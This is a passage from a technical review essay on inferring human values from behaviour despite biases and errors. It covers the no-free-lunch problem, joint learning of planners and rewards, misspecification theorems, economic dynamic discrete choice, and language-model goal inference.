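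He doesn't think human value has a "true essence" for this process to discover. His example of a good extrapolation is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which went well beyond what the phrase's writers intended. If he is right, an AI can't check its extrapolation against a true essence, so people have to judge whether the result is acceptable.

### Are we just writing in the answer?

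The main objection to all these proposals is that they may need so many assumptions that we are in effect writing down human values by hand. Armstrong similarly argued to Kokotajlo that excluding every bad pair would amount to specifying the right one. Programmers may also add their own values while thinking they are only fixing a bug.

Armstrong's reply is that people already share most of the assumptions, so an AI could learn them from us. A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* objected that this is no easier than learning values directly, because our methods for interpreting each other are also hidden in our heads, and many different methods fit what we do. Armstrong agreed that it was no easier, but didn't think it was impossible. He also thought that learning how people interpret each other would help us infer everyone's values, unlike learning one person's values directly.

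The commenter also worried that an AI would copy our errors. If I misjudge what you want, an AI that learns how I reached my judgment will repeat my mistake unless it also has an account of how human reasoning goes wrong, which is what we were trying to find.

In the 2020 talk, Armstrong hoped that a few assumptions would be enough to get started. Psychologists have published a great deal of research on which behaviors are biases, but a machine can't use that research until it can interpret it. Armstrong guessed that the first 2% of the work might be the hardest and the other 98% easy.

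A few assumptions might narrow down human values considerably. In the discussion under *Some Comments*, one reader suggested that an AI could find cases where its possible interpretations disagree, and ask people about them. If each yes-or-no answer excludes half of the remaining interpretations, 20 answers are enough to choose among a million. Programmers would have to build in only the assumption that the answers are reliable. The author doubted that people could answer reliably about the distant future, since their views on it are often contradictory and they have had little time to think about it.

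General assumptions can also conflict. Most parents trust a tired child's yawning over the child's insistence on staying up, but when a dieter eats cake and calls it a mistake, most friends trust the words over the eating. An observer who relies on both behavior and testimony needs to know which to believe in each case. If a short rule covers most such cases, Armstrong's hope is reasonable, but if every case needs its own exception, the critics are right that we would be building the answer into our assumptions.

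## Can goals, beliefs and biases be learned together from data?

If a machine could learn people's errors from the same data as their goals, researchers would have fewer assumptions about human error to write by hand. Two years before Armstrong and Mindermann released their proof, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman tried a limited version of this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). They gave the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit, and regrets smoking. A model that treats errors as random noise could predict this person's behavior well and still infer that they prefer to smoke.

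### Temptation on the way to lunch

Evans and colleagues focused on false beliefs and on *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to value rewards far more when they are immediate. In its simplest form, a reward d days away is valued at 1/(1 + d) of its full amount. Someone who discounts this way prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 they take the $100 instead of waiting one more day.

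In the main example, Alice passes up a nearby donut store and heads for a vegetarian café. On the way she reaches another branch of the store and eats there. If she had wanted a donut all along, she would have gone to the nearer branch. Her route makes sense if she wanted to eat at the café and gave in to temptation.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how much an observer can learn from this. Suppose a donut is worth 10 to Alice and she discounts by the minute. The nearer donut store is 4 minutes away and the café is 7. The other donut store is on her route, 2 minutes before the café.

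- At the start, the nearer donut feels like 10/(1 + 4) = 2. She heads for the café only if it is worth more than 16, because 16/(1 + 7) is also 2.
- At the door of the other donut store, the donut feels like 10. She goes in only if the café is worth less than 30, because 30/(1 + 2) is also 10.

So the café is worth between 16 and 30 to her, and she would have been better off eating there. Beth has the same tastes but knows that she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut store. If the café is worth 20 and the longer route takes 8 minutes, the café feels worth 20/9 to her, or about 2.2, which is still more than the nearer donut. An observer who didn't account for temptation might conclude that Beth takes the longer route because she enjoys walking.

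The method uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels best explain a person's actions. In one test, an agent went to a donut store twice and to a café once. The method assigned a 59% probability to the agent preferring the café. A model without discounting inferred that the agent preferred donuts and treated the café visit as noise.

Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% thought the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly split. Another experiment gave clearer support. In it, 120 people saw earlier trips on which the walker had gone to the café, then rated explanations of walks like Alice's and Beth's. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

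The method can find only the errors that researchers have thought to include. Its answers also depend on the prior. When the researchers gave very noisy agents a lower prior probability, the probability that the agent preferred the café rose above 59%. They could check the method only against other people's judgments, which may share the same mistakes, and they named finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

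### Learning the planner with a neural network

Nobody can list every human bias, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the whole planner from data. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Training adjusts the network until its policy matches what the person does.

They knew about the no-free-lunch result, so they added assumptions. They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This alone doesn't exclude the reversed pair, so they tried adding one of two further assumptions:

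- **The observer knows the rewards in some tasks.** The observer trains the network on those tasks, so that it picks up the person's biases. The observer then freezes the network and adjusts the rewards in the remaining tasks until the network's policy matches the person's.
- **The person is close to optimal.** The observer first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents. The observer then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behavior. Because the network starts out optimal, it should stay fairly close to optimal.

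In the student example, the known-rewards approach is like offering a large prize for handing in several papers on time. If the student clearly wants the prize and still misses the deadlines, the lateness must come from the planner. The observer can then account for this when inferring what the student wants in cases with no prize.

The researchers tested both approaches on twelve simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids, each with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. One agent was optimal, and five had biases. Two of the biased agents discounted hyperbolically, one like Alice and one like Beth. Another planned only a few steps ahead, one overestimated the chance that its moves would succeed, and one underestimated it. The remaining six agents were copies of the first six with Boltzmann noise added. Each approach learned from 8,000 demonstrations, and the known-rewards approach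 was also given the rewards for 7,000 of them.

The researchers scored each method by having a perfect planner pursue the inferred rewards and measuring how much true reward it collected, as a percentage of the maximum. They also measured how well each method predicted the agent's moves after the walls had changed. Shah and colleagues report results for each agent separately, but the table groups the agents.

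| Planner | Reward, six agents without noise | Reward, six agents with noise | Reward, all twelve | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 87% | 47% | 67.0% | 59% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 79.7% | 59% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 87% | 92% | 89.5% | 60% |
| Network with a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86.4% | 61% |
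| Network with no such start | 3% | 3% | 2.6% | 69% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimality | 96% | 48% | 71.9% | 24% |

The network without a near-optimal start predicted the agents' moves best, but a machine pursuing the rewards it inferred would score close to zero. The network was trained only to match behavior, and many wrong pairs of planner and reward function do that very well. In an interview about the paper with Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, Shah said the score was so low because the grids contained both rewards and penalties, so a machine that pursues an arbitrary reward function will gain about as much as it loses.

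The score was 2.6% for all twelve agents. This suggests that the inferred rewards were unrelated to what the agents did, as with the indifferent planner. The no-free-lunch result shows only that such planner-reward pairs exist, but here ordinary training produced one.

The failure is also relevant to the argument about simplicity. Shah told Filan that neural networks tend to learn simple functions, so using one network for every grid acts like a preference for simple planners. That preference didn't lead to the right rewards, but it is much cruder than Kolmogorov complexity, so the failure doesn't refute the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis.

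The near-optimal start averaged 86.4%, compared with 67.0% for assuming optimality. Almost all of this gain came from the agents with noise. For agents without noise, the two methods did equally well, even though five of those six agents were biased. The network may therefore have learned mainly that some agents make random errors.

The best evidence that a network can learn a systematic bias comes from the two noisy hyperbolic discounters. The method scored almost 99% on both with known rewards, but about 76% with the near-optimal start, which was no better than assuming Boltzmann rationality.

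### Does approximate planning cancel the gain?

The paper's abstract is less encouraging than these averages. Shah and colleagues write there that the benefit of learning the planner is "dwarfed" by the loss from using a neural network, which can only approximate good planning. To measure that loss, they replaced the network with an exact planner and inferred the optimal agent's rewards. The exact planner scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards.

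For the near-optimal start, the paper's text gives 86.2%, but its table lists that figure under a variant that trains the planner and the rewards in turn (and averaged 85.0% over all twelve agents). The method the paper describes trains them together, and it scored 88.5%. Using the network therefore lowered the score by roughly 10 to 12 points, depending on which figure is used.

"Dwarfed" is too strong for a loss of this size. Learning the planner gained 7 to 10 points over assuming Boltzmann rationality, and about 20 over assuming optimality. The exact planner did so well on the optimal agent because its assumption about that agent was right. It averaged 71.9% over all twelve agents, less than either learned planner, and scored 8.7% on the agent with Boltzmann noise and no other bias. The abstract's claim fits agents that, unlike people, make no random errors.

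Shah and colleagues did not test exact planners built to match the other agents, so we don't know how much a better network would add. They also point out that their agents were simulated and that people probably have different biases in different tasks. An observer who watches a student drive may learn little about the student's biases in writing.

### Separating goals from false beliefs

Filan objected that many well-known biases are mistakes about the world, while the observer in Shah's experiments assumes that the agent starts from an accurate map. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) deals with false beliefs directly. Its observer shows a person pairs of short clips of a robot's behavior and asks which one they prefer in each pair.

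Suppose a woman is comparing two clips of a robot that she wants to reach some treasure, and the robot loses 1 point with each step. In clip A, it takes one step to the left. In clip B, it takes two steps toward the treasure. An observer who counts only the points within each clip will expect her to prefer A, since the robot loses fewer points. But she will prefer B if she thinks the left side is a dead end, and A if she thinks a robot leaving the left edge reappears on the right, near the treasure.

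Now suppose she prefers A because she wrongly believes that the edges connect. An observer who assumes that her beliefs are correct will conclude that she wants the robot at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy avoid this by adding a term for what she expects to happen after the clip:

score of a clip = rewards during the clip + V(final state)

V is the future reward she expects from a clip's final state, and it can be as wrong as her beliefs. The observer looks for the rewards and the V that best explain her choices. If two clips end in the same state, V is the same for both and cancels out, so any preference between them must come from the rewards along the way.

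Given a clip that ends with a half-finished draft and one that ends with two free weeks and nothing written, the student might choose the second. That choice could reflect either a liking for lateness or an optimistic V. To tell which, the observer could offer two clips that end in the same place, after the semester with the same paper finished, where the student met the deadline in only one. If the student chooses that one, the observer has reason to attribute the earlier choice to optimism.

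Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two axioms, if a reward function and V together fit all of a person's choices between clips, the reward function ranks whole futures as the person does. The first axiom is that some reward function can represent the person's preferences among whole futures. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it.

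In a test of the method, two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The two people often chose different clips, but the method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it learned faster when the two clips being compared ended in the same state.

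These simulated people chose clips by the same rule the method assumed. Under this rule, people can hold any belief about the future, but apart from random errors, they choose the clip they believe best serves their goals. If someone usually picked the clip they liked less, the method would infer the opposite of their actual rewards.

### Watching someone who is still learning

People also make mistakes because they haven't yet found out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi, Gould and Russell, 2026) gives the example of a service that recommends movies to someone who is still trying out genres. The viewer learns how enjoyable each movie was, but the service has data only on which movies the viewer watched.

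One version of the problem assumes only that the viewer's average loss per choice shrinks toward zero. The service can then do nearly as well as the viewer by assuming that the genre the viewer watched last is the best one. If the viewer loses 100 points over 10,000 choices compared with always watching the best genre, the service loses at most 101. But this strategy only copies the viewer, and Christiano had already distinguished copying from the harder task of finding out what someone wants.

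The service can't generally learn how much the viewer likes each genre. A viewer who soon settles on thrillers and never watches anything else doesn't reveal whether they like comedies almost as much or far less. The paper proves that for any method of estimating the rewards, there is some learner for whom the errors never go away.

The service can learn more from a viewer who keeps making errors, as long as it knows what kind they are. The paper's other version assumes that the viewer's estimates approach the truth while their choices stay Boltzmann-rational, with a known amount of noise. The service can then infer the rewards from how often the viewer picks each genre. Suppose the noise parameter σ is 1, the rewards add up to zero, and the viewer settles into watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10%. The rewards are then about 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. The viewer's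 early experiments distort the service's estimates, but their influence fades.

Both versions assume that people eventually learn what is good for them. But the student may have written twenty papers and still not know how long one takes. An observer who trusted either guarantee would wrongly conclude that the student had learned what they like and prefers to start late.

### What economists hold fixed

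Economists have studied a version of this problem since the 1980s under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. They observe a series of choices, such as when people trade in their cars, and look for preferences that would make those choices the best available. They mainly want to predict what people would do under untried policies. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. The study used estimated preferences to predict that lowering that tax and raising the one on gasoline would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue, and cut pollution.

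In the standard economic model, unseen influences make people's choices look random, while in one form of inverse reinforcement learning, people prefer varied behavior. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that both models produce the same policy from the same rewards, so no one can tell from a record of behavior which explanation is right.

The two fields therefore face the same ambiguity, which is large even if people are fully rational. In the earlier example with 10 states and 4 actions, the policy provided 30 numbers. A researcher who also has to infer people's patience and their beliefs about what each action leads to faces 431 unknowns, by the formula that Rawat and Rust give.

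They also give a reward function that fits any behavior perfectly:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

This sets the reward for an action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, again with σ = 1. As in the greedy pair, a student who usually starts late seems to value starting late.

This reward function fails when conditions change, because it mixes what a person enjoys now with what they expect to gain later. If a commuter walks north every morning to catch a train, the function assigns a high reward to walking north. If a closer station then opens to the south, a machine that pursues this reward will keep sending the commuter north.

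Economists usually rule out such answers by assuming that people's beliefs match the real probabilities (*rational expectations*) and that the researcher already knows the reward for one action in each state (an *anchor action*). For instance, a study of people reading serialized fiction set the reward for quitting a story to zero. With 10 states and 4 actions, knowing one reward per state leaves 30 unknown rewards, exactly as many numbers as the policy provides.

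Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous." If the anchor is wrong, the model still fits the observed behavior perfectly, but its rewards are wrong and its predictions for new conditions may also be wrong. Researchers have estimated some models from a control group and then used them to correctly predict how a treatment group would change its behavior. That is good evidence that these models predict well, but a model with both its planner and its rewards reversed would have made the same predictions.

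The assumption of rational expectations rules out the student's mistake. An economist who assumes the student knows how long papers take must explain the late start by something the student wants.

Researchers can also fix the goal and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues on where professional tennis players aim their serves. Anderson and colleagues assumed that a server wants only to win the game, and they limited the form that beliefs could take. They then used the serves to infer each player's beliefs about their chance of winning after serving in each direction. They argued that poor choices came from distorted beliefs. Without the assumption about what servers want, an observer could instead say that a player who serves wide too often enjoys serving wide.

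### Where the fixed part comes from

The successful methods all learn one unknown by fixing another.

| Case | What the observer fixes | What the observer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's walk to lunch | A short list of possible errors | Tastes, beliefs and the strength of each error |
| Grids with known rewards | Some rewards, and one planner for every grid | The planner, then the other rewards |
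| Grids with a near-optimal start | A planner that begins at optimal | The rewards and small departures from optimal |
| Comparing clips | How people combine rewards with expectations | The rewards and the expectations |
| The movie viewer | The way mistakes fade | The best genre, or the value of each genre |
| Serialized fiction | Accurate beliefs and the reward for quitting | The reward for reading on |
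| Tennis serves | The goal of winning | The server's beliefs |

Some of these fixed parts are easier to defend than others. The goal of winning at tennis comes from the rules of the game, although a player with a sore shoulder may also want to protect the shoulder. Experimenters can create similar cases by paying people in lottery tickets, as Filan suggested. Two tickets give twice the chance of the same prize, so they are exactly twice as good as one for anyone who wants the prize and maximizes expected utility.

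An observer could use such tasks to learn how a person plans, but would have to assume that the person plans the same way when nobody is handing out tickets. The observer would also need to know what kind of mistake to look for. Rawat and Rust report that little work has yet examined whether people's poor choices come from false beliefs or from an inability to work out the best action. An assistant would need to know which applies to the student, since better estimates of writing time would help a student who has false beliefs but not one who has trouble turning a good estimate into a plan.

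## How much harm does a wrong assumption about rationality do?

If every planner is possible, an assistant can't guarantee less than half of the largest possible regret. In practice, observers rule out most planners by assuming a particular one, such as Boltzmann rationality, but that planner is never exactly right. Researchers call this mismatch *misspecification*. If a slightly wrong planner always led to only slightly wrong values, observers could improve their models of people step by step and expect their inferences to improve too.

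### Confident and wrong

In 2017, Steinhardt and Evans warned that an observer with a misspecified model can become confident in the wrong values. Their main example is a woman who has nine days to write a paper. Writing it takes 1 unit of effort. Finishing it is worth an unknown amount to her, and that amount shrinks slightly with each day of delay. A rational person would write it on the first day or never, but she waits until the last day.

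They compared two observers. One assumed that she was rational apart from random noise. After six days of delay, this observer was very confident that the paper was worth less to her than the effort of writing it. The other observer allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never became confident of this. An assistant that relied on the first observer might have cancelled the paper on day six, three days before she wrote it. When she did write it, the first observer's estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because noise now seemed the best explanation for everything she had done.

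False beliefs and forgetfulness can mislead an observer in the same way. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed may conclude that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps resetting a password because they forget it, an observer who doesn't account for forgetting may conclude that they enjoy resetting it.

Checking predictions may not expose the error. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does something boring for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. An observer who understands the goal could get every day right, but would do worse than the first after two small mistakes about how the person pursues it. Steinhardt and Evans thought it reasonable to object that finer details of the person's behavior, such as which tasks they choose,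 would reveal the goal. But they noted that in language processing, simple models that ignored grammar had predicted the next word better than models built around grammar.

### Which errors do the standard planners tolerate?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors about a person's planner an observer can tolerate. Let f be the planner the observer assumes and g the person's real planner. The observer sees the policy that g produces from the true reward function and looks for a reward function that would produce the same policy under f. The assumed planner is *robust* to the error if every reward function the observer could find this way is close enough to the true one.

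Skalse and Abate use two standards for "close enough". The weaker one requires the two reward functions to have the same optimal policies. The stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

They examined optimal planners, Boltzmann-rational planners and *entropy-regularized* planners, which give some weight to keeping behavior varied. An entropy-regularized traveler might take a slow direct train instead of a faster route with several connections, because less can go wrong.

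| Assumed planner | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong amount of noise |
| Entropy-regularized | A wrong weight on variety, and some others with no simple description | A wrong weight on variety |

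The result for Boltzmann rationality is encouraging for narrow tasks. An observer with the wrong formula for a driver's errors can still find the best route if, at every junction, the driver takes the best turn more often than any other. The student who starts too late on nine papers out of ten doesn't meet this condition, because the student's most frequent choice isn't the best one.

None of the three planners is robust to a wrong discount rate or wrong environment dynamics (the probabilities that each action leads to each situation). In 2022 Skalse and Abate required exactly the right optimal policies or ranking of policies. They presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct ranking, but two years later they proved that it may not.

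### A small error about patience

For this proof, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, used a distance d between reward functions. It is 0 if they rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated, as most pairs are. The main condition for an assumed planner f to be *ε-robust* to a real planner g is that

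if f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε

Here R₂ is the true reward function and R₁ is one the observer might infer. The definition also requires that f meets the same limit when the assumption is correct, that f can explain every policy g produces, and that f and g differ.

The theorem concerns the discount rate γ, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps with each step of delay. It uses *potential shaping*, which moves reward from one step to another so that the changes cancel out at rate γ. To do this, we choose any number Φ(s) for each state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The theorem says:

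*If a planner f_γ returns the same policy after any potential shaping with γ, and γ₁ ≠ γ₂, then f_γ₁ is not ε-robust to f_γ₂ for any ε < 0.5, in any environment where actions affect what happens next.*

Potential shaping does not change the behavior of any of the three standard planners, so the theorem applies to them. No matter how close the assumed discount rate is to the real one, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be closer to the true one than an unrelated reward function is.

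Suppose a man can walk straight home, for a reward of 0, or stop at a café on the way. His real discount rate is 0.91, but the observer assumes 0.90.

| Reward function | Reaching the café | Walking home from it | Value of stopping at 0.90 | Value of stopping at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Also fits | 901 | −1,000 | 901 − 900 = 1 | 901 − 910 = −9 |

If he is Boltzmann-rational with σ = 1, he stops about 73% of the time. At the assumed discount rate of 0.90, both reward functions predict this exactly, so the observer can't tell which is right. But at his real rate, the best plan under the second is to walk straight home. An assistant that kept using 0.90 in its plans would still send him to the café. The error appears only if the assistant later corrects the discount rate or uses the rewards somewhere else.

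The second reward function is also absurd. It implies that he loves reaching the café and hates leaving it, each at least 900 times as strongly as he values the visit as a whole. But Skalse and Abate's definition describes the worst case, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to rule out robustness. They acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid their negative results, provided the true one remains among them. In this example, if we know that no reward is larger than 10 in size, the same trick can only move the value of stopping to between 0.9 and 1.1, and the recommendation stays the same.

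A similar theorem covers the environment's dynamics. Suppose the observer thinks a floor is slippery, so that a robot steered right is equally likely to go straight right, up and right, or down and right. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both give the opposite amounts for the matching moves to the left. The observer can't distinguish the two reward functions, because both average 1 for steering right and −1 for steering left. But if the floor is actually firm, the robot always goes straight, so it earns more by going right under the first function and by going left under the second.

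Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny change in a person's policy can reverse the inferred values. For example, someone who chooses cake over salad at 50.1% of lunches seems to prefer cake, but at 49.9% they seem to prefer salad. This reversal would do little harm, because the person doesn't care much which they get. But the distance d doesn't depend on how much is at stake, so the reversal is the largest possible error under d.

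### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they also prove a negative result. They describe the reward function with a set of numbers and measure the observer's error by the squared distance between the inferred numbers and the true ones. They measure the error in the assumed planner by *KL divergence*, which is 0 when the planner predicts the right probability for every action and grows as its predictions get worse.

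Hong and colleagues' negative result applies when actions vary continuously, as in steering a car. For any data and any assumed planner, there is a real planner arbitrarily close to the assumed one that makes the observed actions the most likely ones, yet the observer's squared error is more than half of the largest possible. They construct this planner by giving the person a quirk at exactly the actions in the data. In their example, a person picks numbers between 0 and 1. If the person's values are of one extreme kind, they are a billion times more likely to pick numbers in a tiny window around the one the observer saw. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, and it is hard to see why a real person would have a quirk like this.

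Their positive result is

expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average error in the planner

The number c measures how sharply the fit to the data worsens as the observer moves away from the best-fitting rewards. If the planner's error is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.02 when c is 1, but could be as large as 2 when c is 0.01.

The bound requires a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead them to prefer vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation problem can violate this condition.

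Hong and colleagues also prove that the planner's error grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount rate. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem because Hong and colleagues limit the size of rewards and assume that only one reward function fits the data best. Those assumptions exclude cases like the café.

However, an error that grows at most in proportion can still be large. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount rates of 0.90 and 0.91, their formula allows a KL divergence of up to 4.4, which is about as bad as expecting someone to take cake 1% of the time when they take it 99% of the time. In their simulations, though, small errors in the planner led to small errors in the rewards, so the formula may greatly overstate the error.

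Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that in most real cases more than one reward function fits the data best. They also object to using squared distance, because rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for cake are almost equal but lead to opposite choices about whether to eat it. This second objection matters less when the stakes are as small as these numbers than when an assistant uses the rewards in a new environment that magnifies the difference. Hong and colleagues accept that such environments exist.

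*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) extends the optimistic results to an observer who learns from comparisons between pairs of trajectories but has a slightly wrong model of how the world works. It derives an explicit limit on how much the model's error adds to the error in the inferred rewards.

### Can mistakes make values easier to see?

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of bias, including noise, shortsightedness, optimism and loss aversion, and gave the observer the correct model of each. Contrary to their expectation, the observer learned more from the biased person than from a perfectly rational one for seven of the eight biases, at least when the bias had the right strength.

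In the cake example, a rational person who likes cake better than salad always takes cake, whether they like it slightly better or far better. A Boltzmann-rational person with σ at 1 takes cake 73% of the time if it is worth 1 more to them than salad and 88% of the time if it is worth 2 more, so we can infer how much more they value cake from how often they mistakenly choose salad.

Shortsightedness had a similar effect in a simulation of a car merging into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they valued. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake. Watching the shortsighted drivers removed about half of the observer's uncertainty about which of four reward functions they had, compared with less than 1% for the drivers who planned seven steps ahead.

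The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. In Chan and colleagues' study, an observer that treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational could reach conclusions worse than its starting guesses. In one case, a shortsighted walker went to a nearby reward without noticing a distant one, and the observer inferred that the distant reward couldn't be much better.

Still, an approximate model often helped. In many cases, an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even assuming the wrong form of shortsightedness was better than assuming none. So an observer who knows that the student is too optimistic about writing times may not need to know exactly how optimistic. But somebody still has to identify the kind of bias, and Biechy and colleagues ask whether behavior can reveal it.

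### Tests on people

Direct tests on people are scarce. Chan and colleagues used simulations because researchers can't look up a person's true reward function and compare it with the inferred one. If they infer the true one from what the person does or says, they may make the same mistake as the method they are testing.

Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the goal themselves. Ten people tried to land a spacecraft on a pad in the game Lunar Lander, and the observer had to infer where the pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumed skilled play could therefore think the pad was closer to the middle than it was.

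The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and used it in place of the person being observed. They then had the observer assume a series of planners that mixed near-perfect play with the imitation in different proportions. The error in the inferred position fell as the assumed planner became more like the real players. They saw no sign that a small error in the planner could cause a very large error in the inferred position.

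This is good evidence for a task with one unknown number and a goal everyone shares, but weaker evidence about ambitious value learning, where nobody can set the goal in advance. The researchers could also supply planners close to the real one because they already had a program that played like the players.

*From Weights to Words* (2026) uses a different check, asking people to judge the preferences that a model inferred for them. In its experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose movies, and the researchers fitted a model to each person's choices, in some cases with written feedback. This check can catch errors that people recognize in themselves, but the experiments compared ways of describing preferences and collecting data about them, not assumptions about rationality.

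### What makes the harm mild or severe?

The kind of error often matters more than its size. If an observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, misjudging the amount of noise doesn't change the inferred ranking, but a tiny error in the discount rate can, in the worst case, ruin it. Misjudging which options a person had can also be a serious error. Steinhardt and Evans note that an observer who wrongly thinks an action was possible may conclude that the person was determined not to take it. If the library was locked all week, for example, the student's absence is not evidence of how much they wanted to study there.

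Another serious error is to assume that people's choices fit a single scale when they don't. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an invented example with four answers from a language model, a, b, c and d. People prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and c to b 64% of the time, so their preferences form a cycle. The usual method of learning from such comparisons assumes that each answer has a fixed reward and that people are Boltzmann-rational when they choose between two answers. When a or b is compared with c or d, the average log-odds favor a and b. But even with unlimited data, the method gives c and d the higher average reward.

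The harm also depends on how strongly an assistant optimizes the inferred rewards. If they are close to the true rewards by Skalse and Abate's measure, the regret stays limited however strongly the assistant optimizes them. Otherwise, stronger optimization can do much more damage. Skalse and Abate cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that, under certain assumptions, optimizing a reward function that leaves out some of what a person cares about can lead to arbitrarily bad results for that person.

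Suppose an observer treats the student's late nights as deliberate and concludes that the student doesn't value sleep. An assistant that can only choose among schedules the student has followed before might pick the week with the most writing, and the student would lose a few hours of sleep. An assistant that can design any schedule might leave no time for sleep.

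## Do language models already hold the missing assumptions?

An observer who needs a model of human error can look for one in human writing. Advice columnists tell readers which of their habits are mistakes, novelists explain what a character wanted and why things went wrong, and psychologists publish papers on the planning fallacy. A language model trained on enough of this text should learn many of the assumptions that behavior can't supply, without anyone having to list them.

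This is consistent with the no-free-lunch result, because the observer in the theorem has no trusted judgments about mistakes. Suppose the dieter takes salad on Monday and cake on Friday, and a friend says the cake was a mistake and the salad wasn't. If we trust the friend, the remark about the cake rules out the greedy and indifferent pairs, in which the dieter never makes a mistake. The remark about the salad rules out the reversed pair, in which every choice is a mistake. Armstrong expected other bad pairs to take their place, but a language model's training text contains far more than two such remarks.

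Armstrong concluded that a machine can't work out preferences from unlabeled data alone. It needs at least *semi-supervised* learning, which combines a lot of unlabeled data with some labels. Ordinary text contains both, with writers' judgments serving as labels. But writing is also behavior, so relying on those judgments means assuming they are mostly sincere and mostly right. A model trained only to predict text doesn't need that assumption, since it can predict a liar's words as well as an honest person's. We make the assumption when we ask the model what someone wants and act on its answer.

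### Can models tell what people wanted from what they got?

When people behave sensibly, models come fairly close to human observers at inferring their goals. In *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (2025), people watched videos from wearable cameras and picked the wearer's goal from a list. When the options were similar, they were right 93% of the time and the best model was right 84% of the time.

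Recognizing what someone wanted is harder when they ended up with something else. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, adapted the food truck experiment. A man passes an open Chinese restaurant, walks on until he can see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. He probably likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican, which was also available. The researchers gave GPT-4o a description of the walk and 20 possible accounts of his tastes. When they asked it directly, it gave the right account a probability of 1.2%, lower than the 5% it would have given by treating all 20 as equally likely.

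The researchers then divided the problem into steps. For each account, they asked GPT-4o how likely someone with those tastes would be to make each move, then combined the answers using Bayes' rule. The probability of the right account rose to 48.4%. GPT-4o supplied all the likelihoods, so it already contained useful assumptions about how people pursue what they want. Asking it directly hadn't brought them out.

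Gelpí and colleagues had no human scores for the restaurant task. They also used an existing set of questions, about people searching an apartment for something, that humans had also answered. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the four kinds of question, and for all four together.

| What the searcher believes | People | GPT-4 asked directly | GPT-4 with inverse planning |
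|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 85.8% | 48.0% | 78.4% |
| Something false | 76.7% | 42.7% | 46.6% |
| Something that changes during the search | 65.0% | 2.7% | 80.4% |
| All four kinds of question | 74.0% | 34.0% | 67.5% |

Inverse planning brought the overall score close to the human score, but it hardly helped when the searcher had a false belief, which is the case most like the student's.

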